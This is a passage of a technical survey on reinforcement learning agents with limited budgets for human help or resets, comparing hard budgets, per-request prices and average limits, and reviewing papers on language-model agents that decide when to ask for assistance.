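With the budget included, standard planning methods apply again. *Timing is Everything* proves this for its limit of $n$ costly actions. The value of each pair of state and remaining budget satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, under the best action. An optimal policy also exists that depends only on the pair. The bench calculation uses the same equation. Because the budget never rises, each level depends only on itself and the level below, so the calculation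 works upwards from $k=0$.

The larger state set doesn't have to make learning much slower. With a budget of 3 at unit cost, the bench problem has six pairs and the absorbing state, compared with two states in the original. But the chance that the fast action drops the part is 0.2 at every budget level, so a learner that knows this can pool its observations across levels. If it treated the pairs as unrelated, it would have to relearn the risk after every reset.

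Methods that don't involve help requests also put a budget in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several earlier methods for constrained MDPs (CMDPs), in which the agent must keep some cost within a limit. One of them, Simmer, varies the safety budget during training, whereas Sharma and colleagues give the agent the whole intervention budget at the start.

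A budget for help is importantly different from a budget for damage. Castellano and colleagues study an agent that may not take an action that could exceed its damage budget, and they calculate the smallest budget with which each action is safe. If a dropped part counts as one unit of damage, that smallest budget is 0 for the safe action on the bench and 1 for the fast action. A robot that followed the damage-budget rule would never leave the part on the floor permanently.

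The help budget imposes no such rule, so it doesn't limit how much damage the agent does. If the reward for the fast action were 3 instead of 2, that action would be worth about 10.71 with no usable resets, compared with 10 for the safe action. The best policy would then be to keep working fast even when no help is available, and the part would almost certainly end up on the floor permanently.

The MDP is still non-ergodic with a budget. A reset can return the part to the bench, but no action can raise the budget from 2 to 3, so the agent can never return to a state with a larger budget. Whether a finite number of resets is enough to restore the exploration guarantees is a separate question.

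### The two scores, and life after training

Sharma and colleagues keep both of their scores for the augmented MDP. In the continuing setting, a finite budget doesn't raise the best long-run average for a robot that already knows how the bench works. Each reset gains the robot about 4 units, but a finite total gain averages out to zero over an endless run, so the best average is 1 with no resets or with a million. With unlimited resets it rises to $10/6$, or about 1.67, because the robot can work fast forever.

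Sharma and colleagues mention discounted reward, with a discount factor much closer to 1 than usual, as an alternative to this average. Discounted reward is the better choice for finite budgets because it reflects the value of a reset. An average over a long but finite run would also work.

According to a footnote in the appendix, the help actions in the deployment setting exist only during training, and whoever designs the policy should take this into account. In the bench example, the best action during training, with a usable reset, is fast. After deployment, nobody picks up the part, and a policy that always works fast is worth 7.14 instead of 10. Deleting the help action from the trained policy would therefore leave the robot working fast when it no longer should.

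Because the budget is part of the state, the designer can get around this by deploying the policy that the agent would follow with no usable resets, which on the bench means playing safe. But the agent reaches this budget level only after it has used all its help, so it may have had little practice there. It can partly make up for this by planning with what it learned at higher budget levels.

Under the deployment score, rewards during training don't count, so a reset is useful only for what the agent learns afterwards. A robot that already knew the bench would gain nothing from resets. If it didn't know how often the fast action makes the part fall, it might deliberately try that action several times to find out, even though it would never use it after deployment.

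Once the budget runs out and training ends, the learner's best guess at a policy can't improve, so any remaining shortfall adds up to infinity in the deployment score. A slightly flawed policy and a badly flawed one would then get the same score. In practice, a designer has to stop counting after a fixed number of steps, as Sharma and colleagues do in their experiments.

### Resets that arrive at random

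In the same paper's simpler model of human help, a reset occurs with probability $\epsilon$ at every step. The agent doesn't request these resets, so it doesn't have to recognise that it is stuck. The resets carry no penalty and never run out, so the state doesn't need to include a budget.

Random resets also remove the traps from the MDP. *First Passage with Restart in Discrete Time* (2021) proves that if a process restarts with a fixed probability at each step, it keeps returning to every state that it could originally reach in finite time, even if it might never have returned without restarts. *Markov Processes with Restart* (2012) shows that a continuous-time process with restarts settles exponentially fast into a single long-run distribution, wherever it began. In a finite MDP with random resets, every policy therefore has a single recurrent class, which includes all the starting states.

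But most of these resets come at the wrong time. Suppose that resets on the bench arrive at random and the robot can't request any. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fast action is better than the safe one only if $\epsilon$ is above $2/27$, meaning that resets arrive more than once every 13.5 steps on average. When the robot can request help, a single usable reset is enough to make the fast action better. Random resets would have to arrive about once every five steps to be worth as much as that one reset. Requests have this advantage because, with this discount factor, mainly the rewards from the next ten steps or so count. Over a long enough run, an endless supply of random resets would be worth more than a single requested one.

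The waste is larger at realistic reset rates. If a person resets the table at random times, once every 100,000 steps on average, the expected wait after the mug falls is 100,000 steps, no matter how long ago the last reset was. The person may also arrive while the robot is working well and interrupt it. If the robot can tell when something needs fixing, it can request help at that point.

Random resets also have a close connection with discounting. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) includes a proof that if an MDP resets to its start with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, the average reward of a fixed policy is

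$$(1-\gamma) \times \text{its discounted value without resets}.$$

An agent that maximises its average reward under random resets should therefore choose the same policy as one that has no resets and uses a discount factor of $1-\epsilon$. On the bench, the agent should work fast if resets come more often than every six steps on average, and play safe if they come less often. With one reset per 1,000 steps, it should weigh a permanent mistake as if it lasted about 1,000 steps. This is right while the resets continue, but a policy learned this way could be too reckless once they stop.

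In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues used regular intervals between resets instead of random ones. They first trained a standard algorithm on two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a swimming fish, and increased the interval from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply for both, even though the cheetah can run forever and so should not need resets. They attribute the cheetah's drop to the way the algorithm learns values, in which each estimate relies on the next in a chain as long as the interval. Breaking the chain every 1,000 steps largely fixed the problem for the cheetah but not for the fish, which has to reach a target and then get away from it before it can practise again.

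Their main benchmark resets the environment every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task. One task is to insert a peg into a hole. With a reset every 200 steps, a standard algorithm reached the maximum score of 1. With a reset every 100,000 steps, the best of four algorithms scored 0.02, and the peg tended to get stuck around the box that contained the hole. None of these agents could call for help, so the benchmark does not show how well an agent would use a budget.

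Resets can also speed up learning where nothing is irreversible. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained an agent to find a goal on an open grid and returned it to the start at random times without erasing what it had learned. At moderate reset rates, it found a near-optimal route after less training than an agent without resets. The resets cut short long detours, so the agent reached the goal more often, and each success also taught it more about the states near the start. At the best rate, resets at fixed intervals helped more than random ones, but their advantage disappeared faster when resets were too frequent.

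In another of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a weak car had to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. They extended the valley to make it easier to get lost in, and rewarded the car only at the goal. Moderately frequent resets helped, but very frequent ones stopped the car from ever building up speed. Resets did not help in the original, shallower valley.

An agent that calls for help only when it is stuck would miss these benefits. The augmented MDP lets the agent use the help actions in every state, so if it has budget to spare, it can also ask for a reset just to practise again from the start.

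## Should help be limited by a budget, a price or an average?

Sharma and colleagues limit help with a hard budget, which is part of the agent's state. A designer could instead subtract a fixed price from the agent's reward each time it requests help, or require only that the *expected* number of requests stay below some limit. All three discourage unnecessary requests but lead to different behaviour, and only the hard budget limits how many requests the agent can make in a single run.

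### A price for each reset

Take the robot at its bench again, where the safe action earns 1 per step and the fast action earns 2 but drops the part one time in five. Let the robot request as many resets as it likes, at a price of $c$ each. Suppose it normally plays safe and is considering a single fast step, which would earn one extra unit now. With probability 0.2 the part is on the floor at the next step. The robot then pays $c$ and also loses the unit it would have earned while somebody returns the part. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fast step is worthwhile if

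$$1 > 0.9 \times 0.2 \times (1 + c), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c < \tfrac{1}{0.18} - 1 \approx 4.56.$$

The comparison has the same result every time the part is on the bench, no matter how many resets the robot has already used. So the robot always plays fast below 4.56 and never above it.

The total values give the same threshold. A robot that always plays fast and calls whenever the part falls earns

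$$V(c) = 16.95 - 1.53\,c,$$

where 16.95 is its value with free resets, and 1.53 is the expected number of resets, each weighted by the discount factor for the time it happens. This equals 10, the value of always playing safe, when $c$ is about 4.56.

No price makes the robot use help in moderation. At a price of 4.5 it calls about once every six steps forever, although this leaves it with only 10.08 after paying, hardly more than it would earn by playing safe. At 4.6 it never drops the part and so never calls. (If it started with the part on the floor, it would still pay anything up to 9 for a reset, because that is what safe work from the next step on is worth.)

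A price also doesn't cap the number of requests. Over 600 steps, a robot that always plays fast makes about 100 requests on average and usually between 85 and 115, but it could make more. That is fine if $c$ is the true cost of a reset and somebody is always available to provide one, but not if the only person who can help leaves after three requests.

Under a hard budget, the robot behaves as if the price went up with every call. Using a reset lowers the value of its future by 0.88 when it has three usable resets left, by 1.52 when it has two, and by 2.64 when it has one. These losses are all below 4.56, so the robot plays fast. When it has no usable resets left, it can't get another, so it switches to the safe action.

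### A limit on the average

For an average limit, the designer chooses a number $\beta$ and asks for the policy that earns the most expected reward while keeping the expected number of requests, $\mathbb{E}[N]$, at or below $\beta$. This is a constrained MDP. The usual method adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which turns the limit into an adjustable price:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[N] - \beta\big).$$

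The learner raises $\lambda$ when the agent asks for help more often than the limit allows and lowers it when the agent asks less often. For any fixed $\lambda$, the agent's problem is the same as with a price.

On the bench, suppose $\beta$ is 0.76, half of what constant fast work uses (with the same discounting). The multiplier $\lambda$ then moves towards 4.56, where the two actions are equally good. But an agent that always takes the better action jumps between 1.53 resets and none as $\lambda$ crosses that value, so it has to randomise to use exactly 0.76. For example, it could toss a coin at the start of each run to decide whether to play fast or safe throughout. This meets the limit and earns 13.47 on average, but over 600 steps, half the runs involve about 100 requests and the other half none. Tossing the coin at every step would even out the runs, but there would still be no maximum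 number of requests in a run.

An average limit is a looser guarantee than a hard limit, but it allows more reward. With an average limit of one discounted reset, the robot can earn 14.56, compared with 12.93 under a hard limit of one reset. Most of the difference comes from using more help. The hard-limited robot uses only 0.64 discounted resets on average, because its one reset comes after some delay, and an average limit of 0.64 would also earn 12.93. At equal expected use, then, the hard limit doesn't reduce reward on the bench, because the bench has only one kind of risk. In a task where some runs need much more help than others, a hard limit would usually reduce reward.

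A designer can also limit the average amount of help per step, which makes more sense for a robot that works for years. One reset every 12 steps on average raises the bench robot's long-run average reward from 1 to 1.33. No finite budget can produce this increase.

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, point out that combining two aims in a weighted sum gives the designer no control over the balance between them. In their example, a car company can choose how to weight speed and crashes, but not the trade-off that the resulting policy makes. A constrained MDP solves this with a limit that the designer has to fix before training. In a *budgeted MDP*, which Carrara and colleagues credit to Boutilier and Lu (2016), the limit is an input to the policy, so the designer can change it without retraining.

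At each step, the policy for a budgeted MDP picks an action and a budget for the next step. If the current budget $\beta$ lies between the expected costs $q_1$ and $q_2$ of two suitable options, the policy takes the higher-cost one with probability $(\beta - q_1)/(q_2 - q_1)$. For the bench with $\beta = 0.76$, that gives the coin toss. The budget therefore limits *expected* cost, and an unlucky run can exceed it. Carrara and colleagues prove that their version of the Bellman equation lacks the property that normally guarantees convergence, although their method did converge in simulated dialogue and driving tasks.

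| Limit | Guarantee on a single run | Behaviour on the bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard budget | Requests never exceed the budget | Fast while a usable reset is left, then safe |
| Fixed price | None | Always fast below 4.56, always safe above it |
| Limit on the expected number | None; the limit holds on average over many runs | A random mixture of fast and safe |

### Penalising overspending or ruling it out

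*Timing is Everything* uses a penalty to enforce a hard budget on the agent's actions. Its algorithm, LICRA, has one policy that proposes an action and another that decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. The state includes the number of actions left, and once that drops below zero, the agent receives $-\Delta$ at every step instead of its normal reward. The paper states that the limit then holds with probability 1, but this is true only if $\Delta$ is large enough and the agent has already learned to avoid the penalty, so the agent can still exceed the budget during training.

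In one test, LICRA drove a simulated car with little fuel. Accelerating or braking harder used more fuel, and running out brought a large penalty. Most of the other algorithms learned nothing, probably because they ran out of fuel while exploring. LICRA could choose to do nothing while exploring. Another algorithm, designed for constrained MDPs, matched LICRA in some runs but was slower and less reliable.

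*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the remaining budget in the state, but it takes the safer approach of masking (removing) every action that would exceed that budget. Doing nothing uses none of the budget and is always allowed. The budget therefore can't go below zero on any run, from the first step of training. An action may use up the budget exactly, so a budget of three units allows three resets at one unit each, one more than under Sharma and colleagues' formula. An agent with no budget left continues without help.

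The interventions in these two papers are the agent's own costly actions rather than calls to a person, but they are accounted for in the same way. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, Mguni and colleagues trained an agent to decide when to give insulin and whether to use a fast-acting or long-acting kind. It kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a single policy that had the same information but did not decide separately whether to intervene. Making that decision separately also brought higher returns whenever the budget was tight enough to matter, but no advantage when interventions were unlimited.

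The proof that a simple version of the method converges requires the agent to try every allowed action infinitely often at every budget level. This is possible if each episode starts with a full budget, but not if one budget must last for all of training.

### Finding the right price for a language-model agent

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, study language-model agents that can ask for help a limited number of times per task. The help comes from a stronger model, or from extra computation that generates up to five possible actions and picks the best. They describe the difficulty of tuning the reward, since an agent encouraged to ask too much uses up its budget early, and one encouraged too little never asks. On the bench, a robot with three resets would use them all in about 18 steps at a price of 4, and none at a price of 5. Using resets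 early does little harm there, because every drop is alike. In a household task, an agent that asks too early may have no help left when it really needs it.

Ordinarily, a designer has to train an agent at one price for help, count its requests, adjust the price and train again. Min and colleagues avoid most of this work.

1. They run a weak agent on the training tasks, trigger help at random at various rates, and record how often each state leads to each other state with and without help.
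2. They train a scoring model to estimate the probability of success from each state.
3. For a price $r$ per request, they use dynamic programming to calculate when the agent should ask and how many requests to expect. If the expected number misses the target, they change $r$ and calculate again.
4. They train a second language model to reproduce the resulting decisions on new tasks.

The third step splits the value of a state $s$ into expected success and expected requests, just as $V(c)$ did for the bench:

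$$V_s(r) = S_s - r\,M_s.$$

The agent should ask for help if doing so raises its chance of success by more than $r$ times the number of extra requests, including later ones. Each calculation takes minutes and needs no new help. The search could not reach an expected 0.76 requests on the bench, because the expected number there jumps from 1.53 to zero. Household tasks have many different states, so the expected number changes in smaller steps.

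Each task requires an agent to find and move objects in a house that it perceives through text. The harder type includes ambiguous hints, and a person may move things while the agent works. The results below are from 40 test tasks of each type, for a small Llama model that could call on a better-trained model of the same size.

| When the agent got help | Harder tasks: success | Requests per task | Pick-and-place: success | Requests per task |
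| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 30% | 0 | 35% | 0 |
| At random, 10% of states | 47.5% | 1.1 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| At random, 30% of states | 50% | 2.9 | 50% | 1.5 |
| At the 10% of states with the lowest scores | 42.5% | 1.0 | 32.5% | 0.6 |
| At the 30% of states with the lowest scores | 42.5% | 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.2 |
| Min and colleagues, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 | 60% | 1.6 |
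| Low price | 60% | 2.2 | 64.9% | 2.9 |
| Always | 67.5% | 7.8 | 60% | 4.6 |

On the harder tasks, one well-timed request did nearly as well as help at every step, with success rates of 62.5% and 67.5%, though that gap is only two of 40 tasks. Extra computation was less effective, with 3.2 requests per task bringing success to 50%, compared with 63% for constant use.

On the harder tasks, asking whenever the estimated chance of success was low did worse than asking at random. The stronger model would briefly improve the situation, the weak one would take over and get into trouble again, and the agent would ask again. To decide when to ask, the agent needs to know how much a request would change what happens afterwards, but the estimate only measures how bad the current state is.

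The method controls only the expected number of requests, and only roughly. On pick-and-place tasks, the agents made 60% to 80% more requests than predicted. On the harder tasks, the prediction was exact at the high price but half the true figure at the low price. Min and colleagues attribute many of the failures at the high price to frequent help, which they say took the weak model into unfamiliar states. Their figures contradict this, since the high price led to the fewest requests.

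### Budgets and prices in 2026

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed penalty for each consultation with a hard cap of four consultations. Its controller, ARIA, decides when a cheap model should consult a stronger one, and learns from a score of 1 for a solved task minus the penalties. ARIA's state records whether the model has already had advice but not how many consultations remain, so ARIA can't save the last one for later.

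On a set of software-repair tasks, the cheap model alone solved 18% for a total of $11.48, and the stronger one alone solved 62% for $45.90. With ARIA, the cheap model solved 48% for $22.09, using 2.78 consultations per task. A similar number of consultations at random times raised success only to 28%. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the price to five times its original level, consultations fell to 1.55 per task and success to 29.3%. They recalculated these policies from old training runs instead of training new ones, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of price. Good timing wasn't always enough, because in 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on these tasks, the cheap model failed mainly because it ignored relevant advice.

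Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, start from a limit on the average cost of advice across many problems. They decided against a Lagrange multiplier because they expected training to be unstable if the model learned when to ask and what to ask at the same time. Rewarding only correct answers can teach the model to ask too often, which is the opposite problem to a high price. They therefore first reward a small model for asking about problems it usually fails to solve alone and for not asking about the rest. Before this training, the model asked less often on harder problems. Afterwards, it asked for advice on 20% of problems in a fairly easy mathematics test and 85% in a hard one. The method allows at most one request per problem but does not directly enforce the average limit.

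The clearest evidence for hard caps comes from agents that ask users questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They measured the burden on the user by counting one unit per question, plus up to two more if the question was hard to read or unnecessary. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. A cap of one question cut the burden by 73%, and the agents kept 86% of their reward. A cap of three cut it by 36%, and they kept 94%. These reward figures understate the loss, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward. Of the reward that came from asking, agents kept 49% with a cap of one and 80% with a cap of three.

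Softer limits did little to reduce the burden. Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut it by only 16%, and a rule that let an agent ask only if it estimated that the answer was worth more than a set amount, in effect a price, did not cut it at all. A price works only if the agent can judge what help is worth, and many of these models judged it badly. In one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points of reward from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues weighed reward against burden, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a cap of one.

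The helper in these studies is another model or a simulated user. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) trained an agent to consult human experts while playing Minecraft. They report that this raised success rates by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones, with little human involvement.

Help is also limited when one person supervises several agents, because that person can answer only one question at a time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this limit and puts a price on each question, each answer and each period in which a task remains unfinished. An agent can search for the missing information itself, or do other work while it waits for an answer. Having other work can make it worthwhile to ask earlier, since the agent loses less time waiting. The best question to answer first depends on all the questions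 in the queue, so no rule that scores each agent separately is optimal. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the total cost under this method was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules for when to ask.

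## Does a finite budget of resets restore the exploration guarantees?

A finite budget of resets does not, in general, restore the exploration guarantees. Unlimited resets do, because the agent can then recover from any mistake. A fixed number is enough only if it covers every fatal mistake the agent might have to make while learning, and an agent that starts out knowing nothing can't tell how many resets that will take.

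### Unlimited resets

Suppose a reset works from every state, takes one step and always leads to the same starting state. From any state, the agent can then reset and travel to any state reachable from the start. If it gets stuck on the way, it can reset and try again, so the expected number of steps is finite. With unreachable states left out, the MDP is therefore communicating and its diameter is finite.

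In the bench example, where the fast action drops the part one time in five, the diameter falls from infinity to 5. This is because the robot needs one step to get the part from the floor to the bench and an average of five to get it from the bench to the floor. UCRL2's regret bound then applies again.

That bound includes lost reward but not the number of resets. When the fast action earns 2 and the safe one earns 1, the best policy resets every six steps forever, so a learner that matches it asks a person for a reset about 170,000 times in a million steps.

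Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, studies resets that the agent should learn to do without. A *reset-equipped MDP* has a starting state $s_i$ and an action, RESET, that always leads to $s_i$ and earns nothing. Dai makes three assumptions:

1. The best long-run average reward from $s_i$ is the same with RESET as without it.
2. The agent has some chance of reaching every state from $s_i$.
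3. The state $s_i$ is not transient.

The first assumption means that some best policy never resets, which suits a robot that will have no help after training. On the bench, it holds only if the fast action earns at most 1.2. At exactly 1.2, an average round of fast work earns 6 in six steps, the same as safe work, so a learner could reset every six steps forever without any regret. Dai counts resets separately from regret, which would reveal such a learner's constant resetting.

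A reset-equipped MDP that meets the second assumption is communicating, so UCRL2 works on it without changes but wastes resets, because it treats RESET like any other unknown action and makes optimistic assumptions about where it leads. With eight states, four actions and a failure probability of 0.1, UCRL2 at step 10,000 would need about 380 resets from a single state before it could rule out that another reset there was certain to lead to the best state. Dai's version, Reset-UCRL, is given the effect and reward of RESET in advance, so it doesn't need to experiment to learn them.

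Dai tested this on a simulated race track with four positions. At each position, one action moves the car forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes it, and two other actions always crash it. A crashed car stays where it is until a reset. Reset-UCRL earned more reward and used fewer resets than two versions of UCRL2, and it never reset a car that was still on the track.

This evidence is weak because Dai shows only typical runs and proves no limit on the number of resets. The track also breaks the first assumption, because without resets every car eventually crashes and its average reward is zero. With resets, the best policy earns about 0.15 per step. It resets on purpose at the last position because RESET returns the car to the first position more reliably than driving does.

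### Guarantees that need more and more help

In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, Nguyen and Cheng (2023) prove a limit on the number of resets. Their agent trains in episodes of $H$ steps, each starting where the last one ended. If the agent enters a state that would normally require human intervention, it is reset automatically and earns no more reward in that episode. It doesn't know in advance which states these are. One part of the algorithm improves the policy under the current penalty for resets, and another adjusts the penalty, which can differ between starting states.

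For a finite MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Nguyen and Cheng show that, with high probability, regret and the number of resets after $K$ episodes are both at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{S^3 A^3 H^4 K},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The comparison is with the best policy that never triggers a reset. The number of resets per episode therefore goes to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing and eventually exceeds any fixed budget. It is also very loose. With four states, two actions and ten-step episodes, it stays above one reset per episode, which is the most there can be, until about the five-millionth episode, even if we ignore the constants.

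The proof assumes that, wherever an episode starts, some policy can complete it without a reset. Nguyen and Cheng explain why assuming this only for the first episode isn't enough. A reset might put the agent in a state from which every action leads to another reset, so that one early mistake causes a reset in every later episode. This could happen if a person always put the mug back on the rim of the table.

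*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) lets the learner request information instead of rescue. The learner specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when that policy runs. In a large class of multichain MDPs, the paper's algorithm keeps a form of regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ while requesting on the order of $\log T$ recorded steps. The number of steps grows very slowly, but it also eventually exceeds any fixed budget.

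### Why a fixed budget is different

The augmented MDP is still non-ergodic because the remaining budget can never increase. Its diameter is therefore infinite, even if the agent can get from any arrangement of the table to any other.

The newer bounds, which use the largest difference in total reward between two starting states, don't help either. Without a usable reset, the difference between starting with a mug on the table and starting with it on the floor still grows without limit.

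If every intervention costs at least $c_{\min}$, the agent gets the most usable resets when each one costs exactly that much. The number is then

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{h_{\max}}{c_{\min}} \right\rceil - 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a budget of 60 minutes and at least 8 minutes per visit, the agent gets at most seven resets.

Sharma and colleagues require every cost to be positive but don't set a minimum. If the numbers of states and help actions are finite, the smallest cost can serve as $c_{\min}$. With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest cost. If the first reset costs half the budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the budget never runs out. In practice, each reset has a minimum cost because somebody has to walk to the table.

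### Ten levers

A robot faces $m$ levers that it has never tried. One of them earns 1 at every step from then on. Each of the others is a trap in which the robot earns nothing until somebody resets it, which takes one step. The robot has $B$ usable resets. (The Heaven or Hell problem is the case with two levers and no resets.)

The robot can pull $B+1$ levers, because it doesn't need a reset before the first. If the good lever is equally likely to be any of them, and the robot never repeats a trap, its chance of finding it is

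$$\frac{B+1}{m}, \qquad \text{for } B \le m-1.$$

If one of ten levers is good and the other nine are traps, a robot with three resets can try four levers, so it has a 40% chance of finding the good one. It needs nine resets to be certain of pulling the good lever. After falling into nine traps, it knows by elimination which lever is good, but it still needs the ninth reset to go back and pull it.

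No method does better, because the robot learns nothing about a lever until it pulls it. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, every algorithm therefore does badly in some case. For at least one position of the good lever, its chance of success is at most 40%. Its expected regret is then at least $0.6\,T$, compared with $0.9\,T$ without resets, and still grows in proportion to $T$. For any finite budget, enough levers make the chance of success arbitrarily small. With a thousand levers, three resets give a 0.4% chance.

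With nine resets and ten levers, the robot loses at most 18 units of reward, two for each trap, no matter how long it runs. A finite budget restores the guarantee if the designer knows a limit on the number of traps and can provide a reset for each.

The number of resets needed rises when one choice follows another. Suppose the robot must pass through five rooms in a row, each with ten levers, and only the good lever opens the door out. A reset sends the robot back to the first room, but it remembers which levers it has tried. It needs 45 resets to be certain of getting through, and with three resets its chance is about 1 in 1,800.

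*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses levers that do damage only some of the time. If good levers never do damage, the agent can drop each lever the first time it causes any. The agent pulls a lever that does damage on one pull in ten an average of ten times before dropping it, but the lever still does damage only once. One reset per bad lever is therefore enough, as with the traps.

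Identifying a bad lever takes many more failures if good levers sometimes fail too, because a single failure is then weak evidence. Suppose the agent has to drop levers that fail more than 11% of the time, while keeping at least 95% of those that fail no more than 10% of the time. Under Castellano and colleagues' bound, detecting a lever that fails just over 11% of the time may take about 5,550 pulls, about 610 of which would do damage.

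Castellano and colleagues also extend the method to MDPs, where the agent rules out state-action pairs. They prove that it finds all the unsafe pairs in a finite expected time. But their agent can sample any pair at will and continues learning after every accident, so it effectively has unlimited resets. In their simulation, a robot steering around an obstacle learned over two million episodes which of 28,224 pairs to avoid. A budget of a few dozen resets would be too small for that task.

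### A safe option, and levers that are alike

The robot might also have an ordinary job, which it knows to be safe and which earns 0.6 per step. With three resets and ten levers, it should then pull a lever only while it has a reset left. If the first three levers are traps, an unprotected fourth pull has a one in seven chance of earning 1 per step, which is worse than the job. The robot therefore finds the good lever 30% of the time and otherwise takes the job, for a long-run average of 0.72 per step. It would average 0.4 with the resets but no job, and 0.6 with the job but no resets.

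With the safe job, the robot gives up the last gamble, so it is less likely to find the good lever but can never end up with nothing. Its expected regret is $0.28\,T$, which still grows linearly in $T$.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, obtain a similar result for a budget that can rise as well as fall. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown random payoffs between −1 and 1, adds each payoff to its budget, and must stop if the budget reaches zero. They prove that no policy has regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in every such problem. Part of the reason is that bad luck can ruin an agent whatever it chooses. For example, if every option loses a unit at least 40% of the time, an agent that starts with three units has at least a 6.4% chance of running out within three rounds.

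They settle for a policy that nobody can improve in one problem without making it worse in another. The order in which the robot tries the levers involves this trade-off, since trying one lever earlier means trying another later.

Riou and colleagues also describe how Kumar and Kleinberg got around this problem in 2022, by assuming an option that earns no reward but always adds to the budget. Regret then grows only like $\log T$. Riou and colleagues object that most of their intended applications, such as drug trials, offer no such option.

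For a robot, though, a designer can often come close to it by refilling the help budget. With three resets a week, the robot in the worst case finds the good lever early in the third week. A mug on the floor stays there for a week at most. Running out of resets is no longer permanent because $h$ can go up again, provided that the environment rejects a request that exceeds the remaining budget instead of ending the run.

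Similarity between levers also helps, by reducing the number of trials. If the ten levers come in three colours and levers of the same colour do the same thing, two resets are enough. Plaut and colleagues use a gradual version of this idea, which they call local generalization, in which the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, but less reliably the more they differ.

An assumption like this is necessary when the options are continuous. If the robot turns a dial instead of pulling a lever, it has infinitely many settings to choose from, and no finite number of resets lets it try them all. If it knows that the good settings span a tenth of the dial, ten evenly spaced trials are enough to find one. With two dials, and good settings that span a tenth of each, it may need a hundred trials, and with three dials it may need a thousand.

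### What the person has to do

So far, we have assumed that every reset works perfectly. The first way this can fail is that nobody responds to a request. Suppose each request uses up one unit of budget but brings help only 80% of the time. Three requests then produce 2.4 resets on average, and the chance of finding the good lever among ten falls from 40% to 34%. If only successful requests use up budget, failed requests delay the robot but don't reduce the number of levers it can try.

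The robot also has to recognise that it is stuck. This is easy when a good lever gives a reward immediately. If the good lever instead gives a reward on a random 1% of steps, a robot that has received nothing for 100 steps can't conclude much, because this happens 37% of the time even with the good lever. It takes about 300 steps for that probability to fall below 5%. A robot that gives up too soon uses a reset to abandon the good lever and then wrongly rules it out.

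Even when the damage is obvious, the agent may not know which action caused it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a chain of states that ends in a visible accident, which became unavoidable when the agent entered the chain. An agent that attributes the accident to its last action will repeat the mistake and use up another reset. With a simulator, it could work backwards from the accident to find the point where it became unavoidable.

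The robot also needs at least a rough estimate of how much of the budget each request will use. Suppose it has two units left, and fetching the mug uses either one unit or three, depending on where the mug rolled. If it uses three, the request ends the training, so a robot that can still do some useful work has to weigh that work against the risk.

The most serious assumption is that a person can repair the damage. A broken mug can be replaced, but Plaut and colleagues are concerned with car crashes and surgical errors, which no later good performance can make up for. In the model, a patient's injury is part of the state, so no available action leads back to the start. Returning only the robot to its starting position is therefore not a reset in Dai's sense. Small risks of irreparable damage add up. If one trap in twenty does such damage, a robot with unlimited resets finds the good lever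 among ten only 80% of the time.

### What the budget is good for

An ordinary training run also uses human labour, but the reward function usually omits it. Sharma and colleagues point out that some supervision may be worth the labour because it shortens training, and that the best balance depends on the task. If the agent can request help and the reward function penalizes each request, the agent can work out that balance by ordinary planning.

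Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, the first of ten levers has turned out to be a trap, and the designer subtracts a fixed penalty from the robot's reward for each reset. The next lever has a one in nine chance of being good, so a robot that looks only one pull ahead would request a reset only if the penalty were at most 111 units. A robot that plans further ahead expects to need five resets, after which it will earn about 990 units on average, so it should request a reset whenever the penalty is below 198. With a penalty of 150, the first robot stays in the trap for the rest of the run, while the second keeps requesting resets until it finds the good lever.

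The designer can use the same figures to choose a hard budget. In a run of this length, each usable reset up to the ninth adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth about 100 units.

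## How well do agents learn when to ask for a reset?

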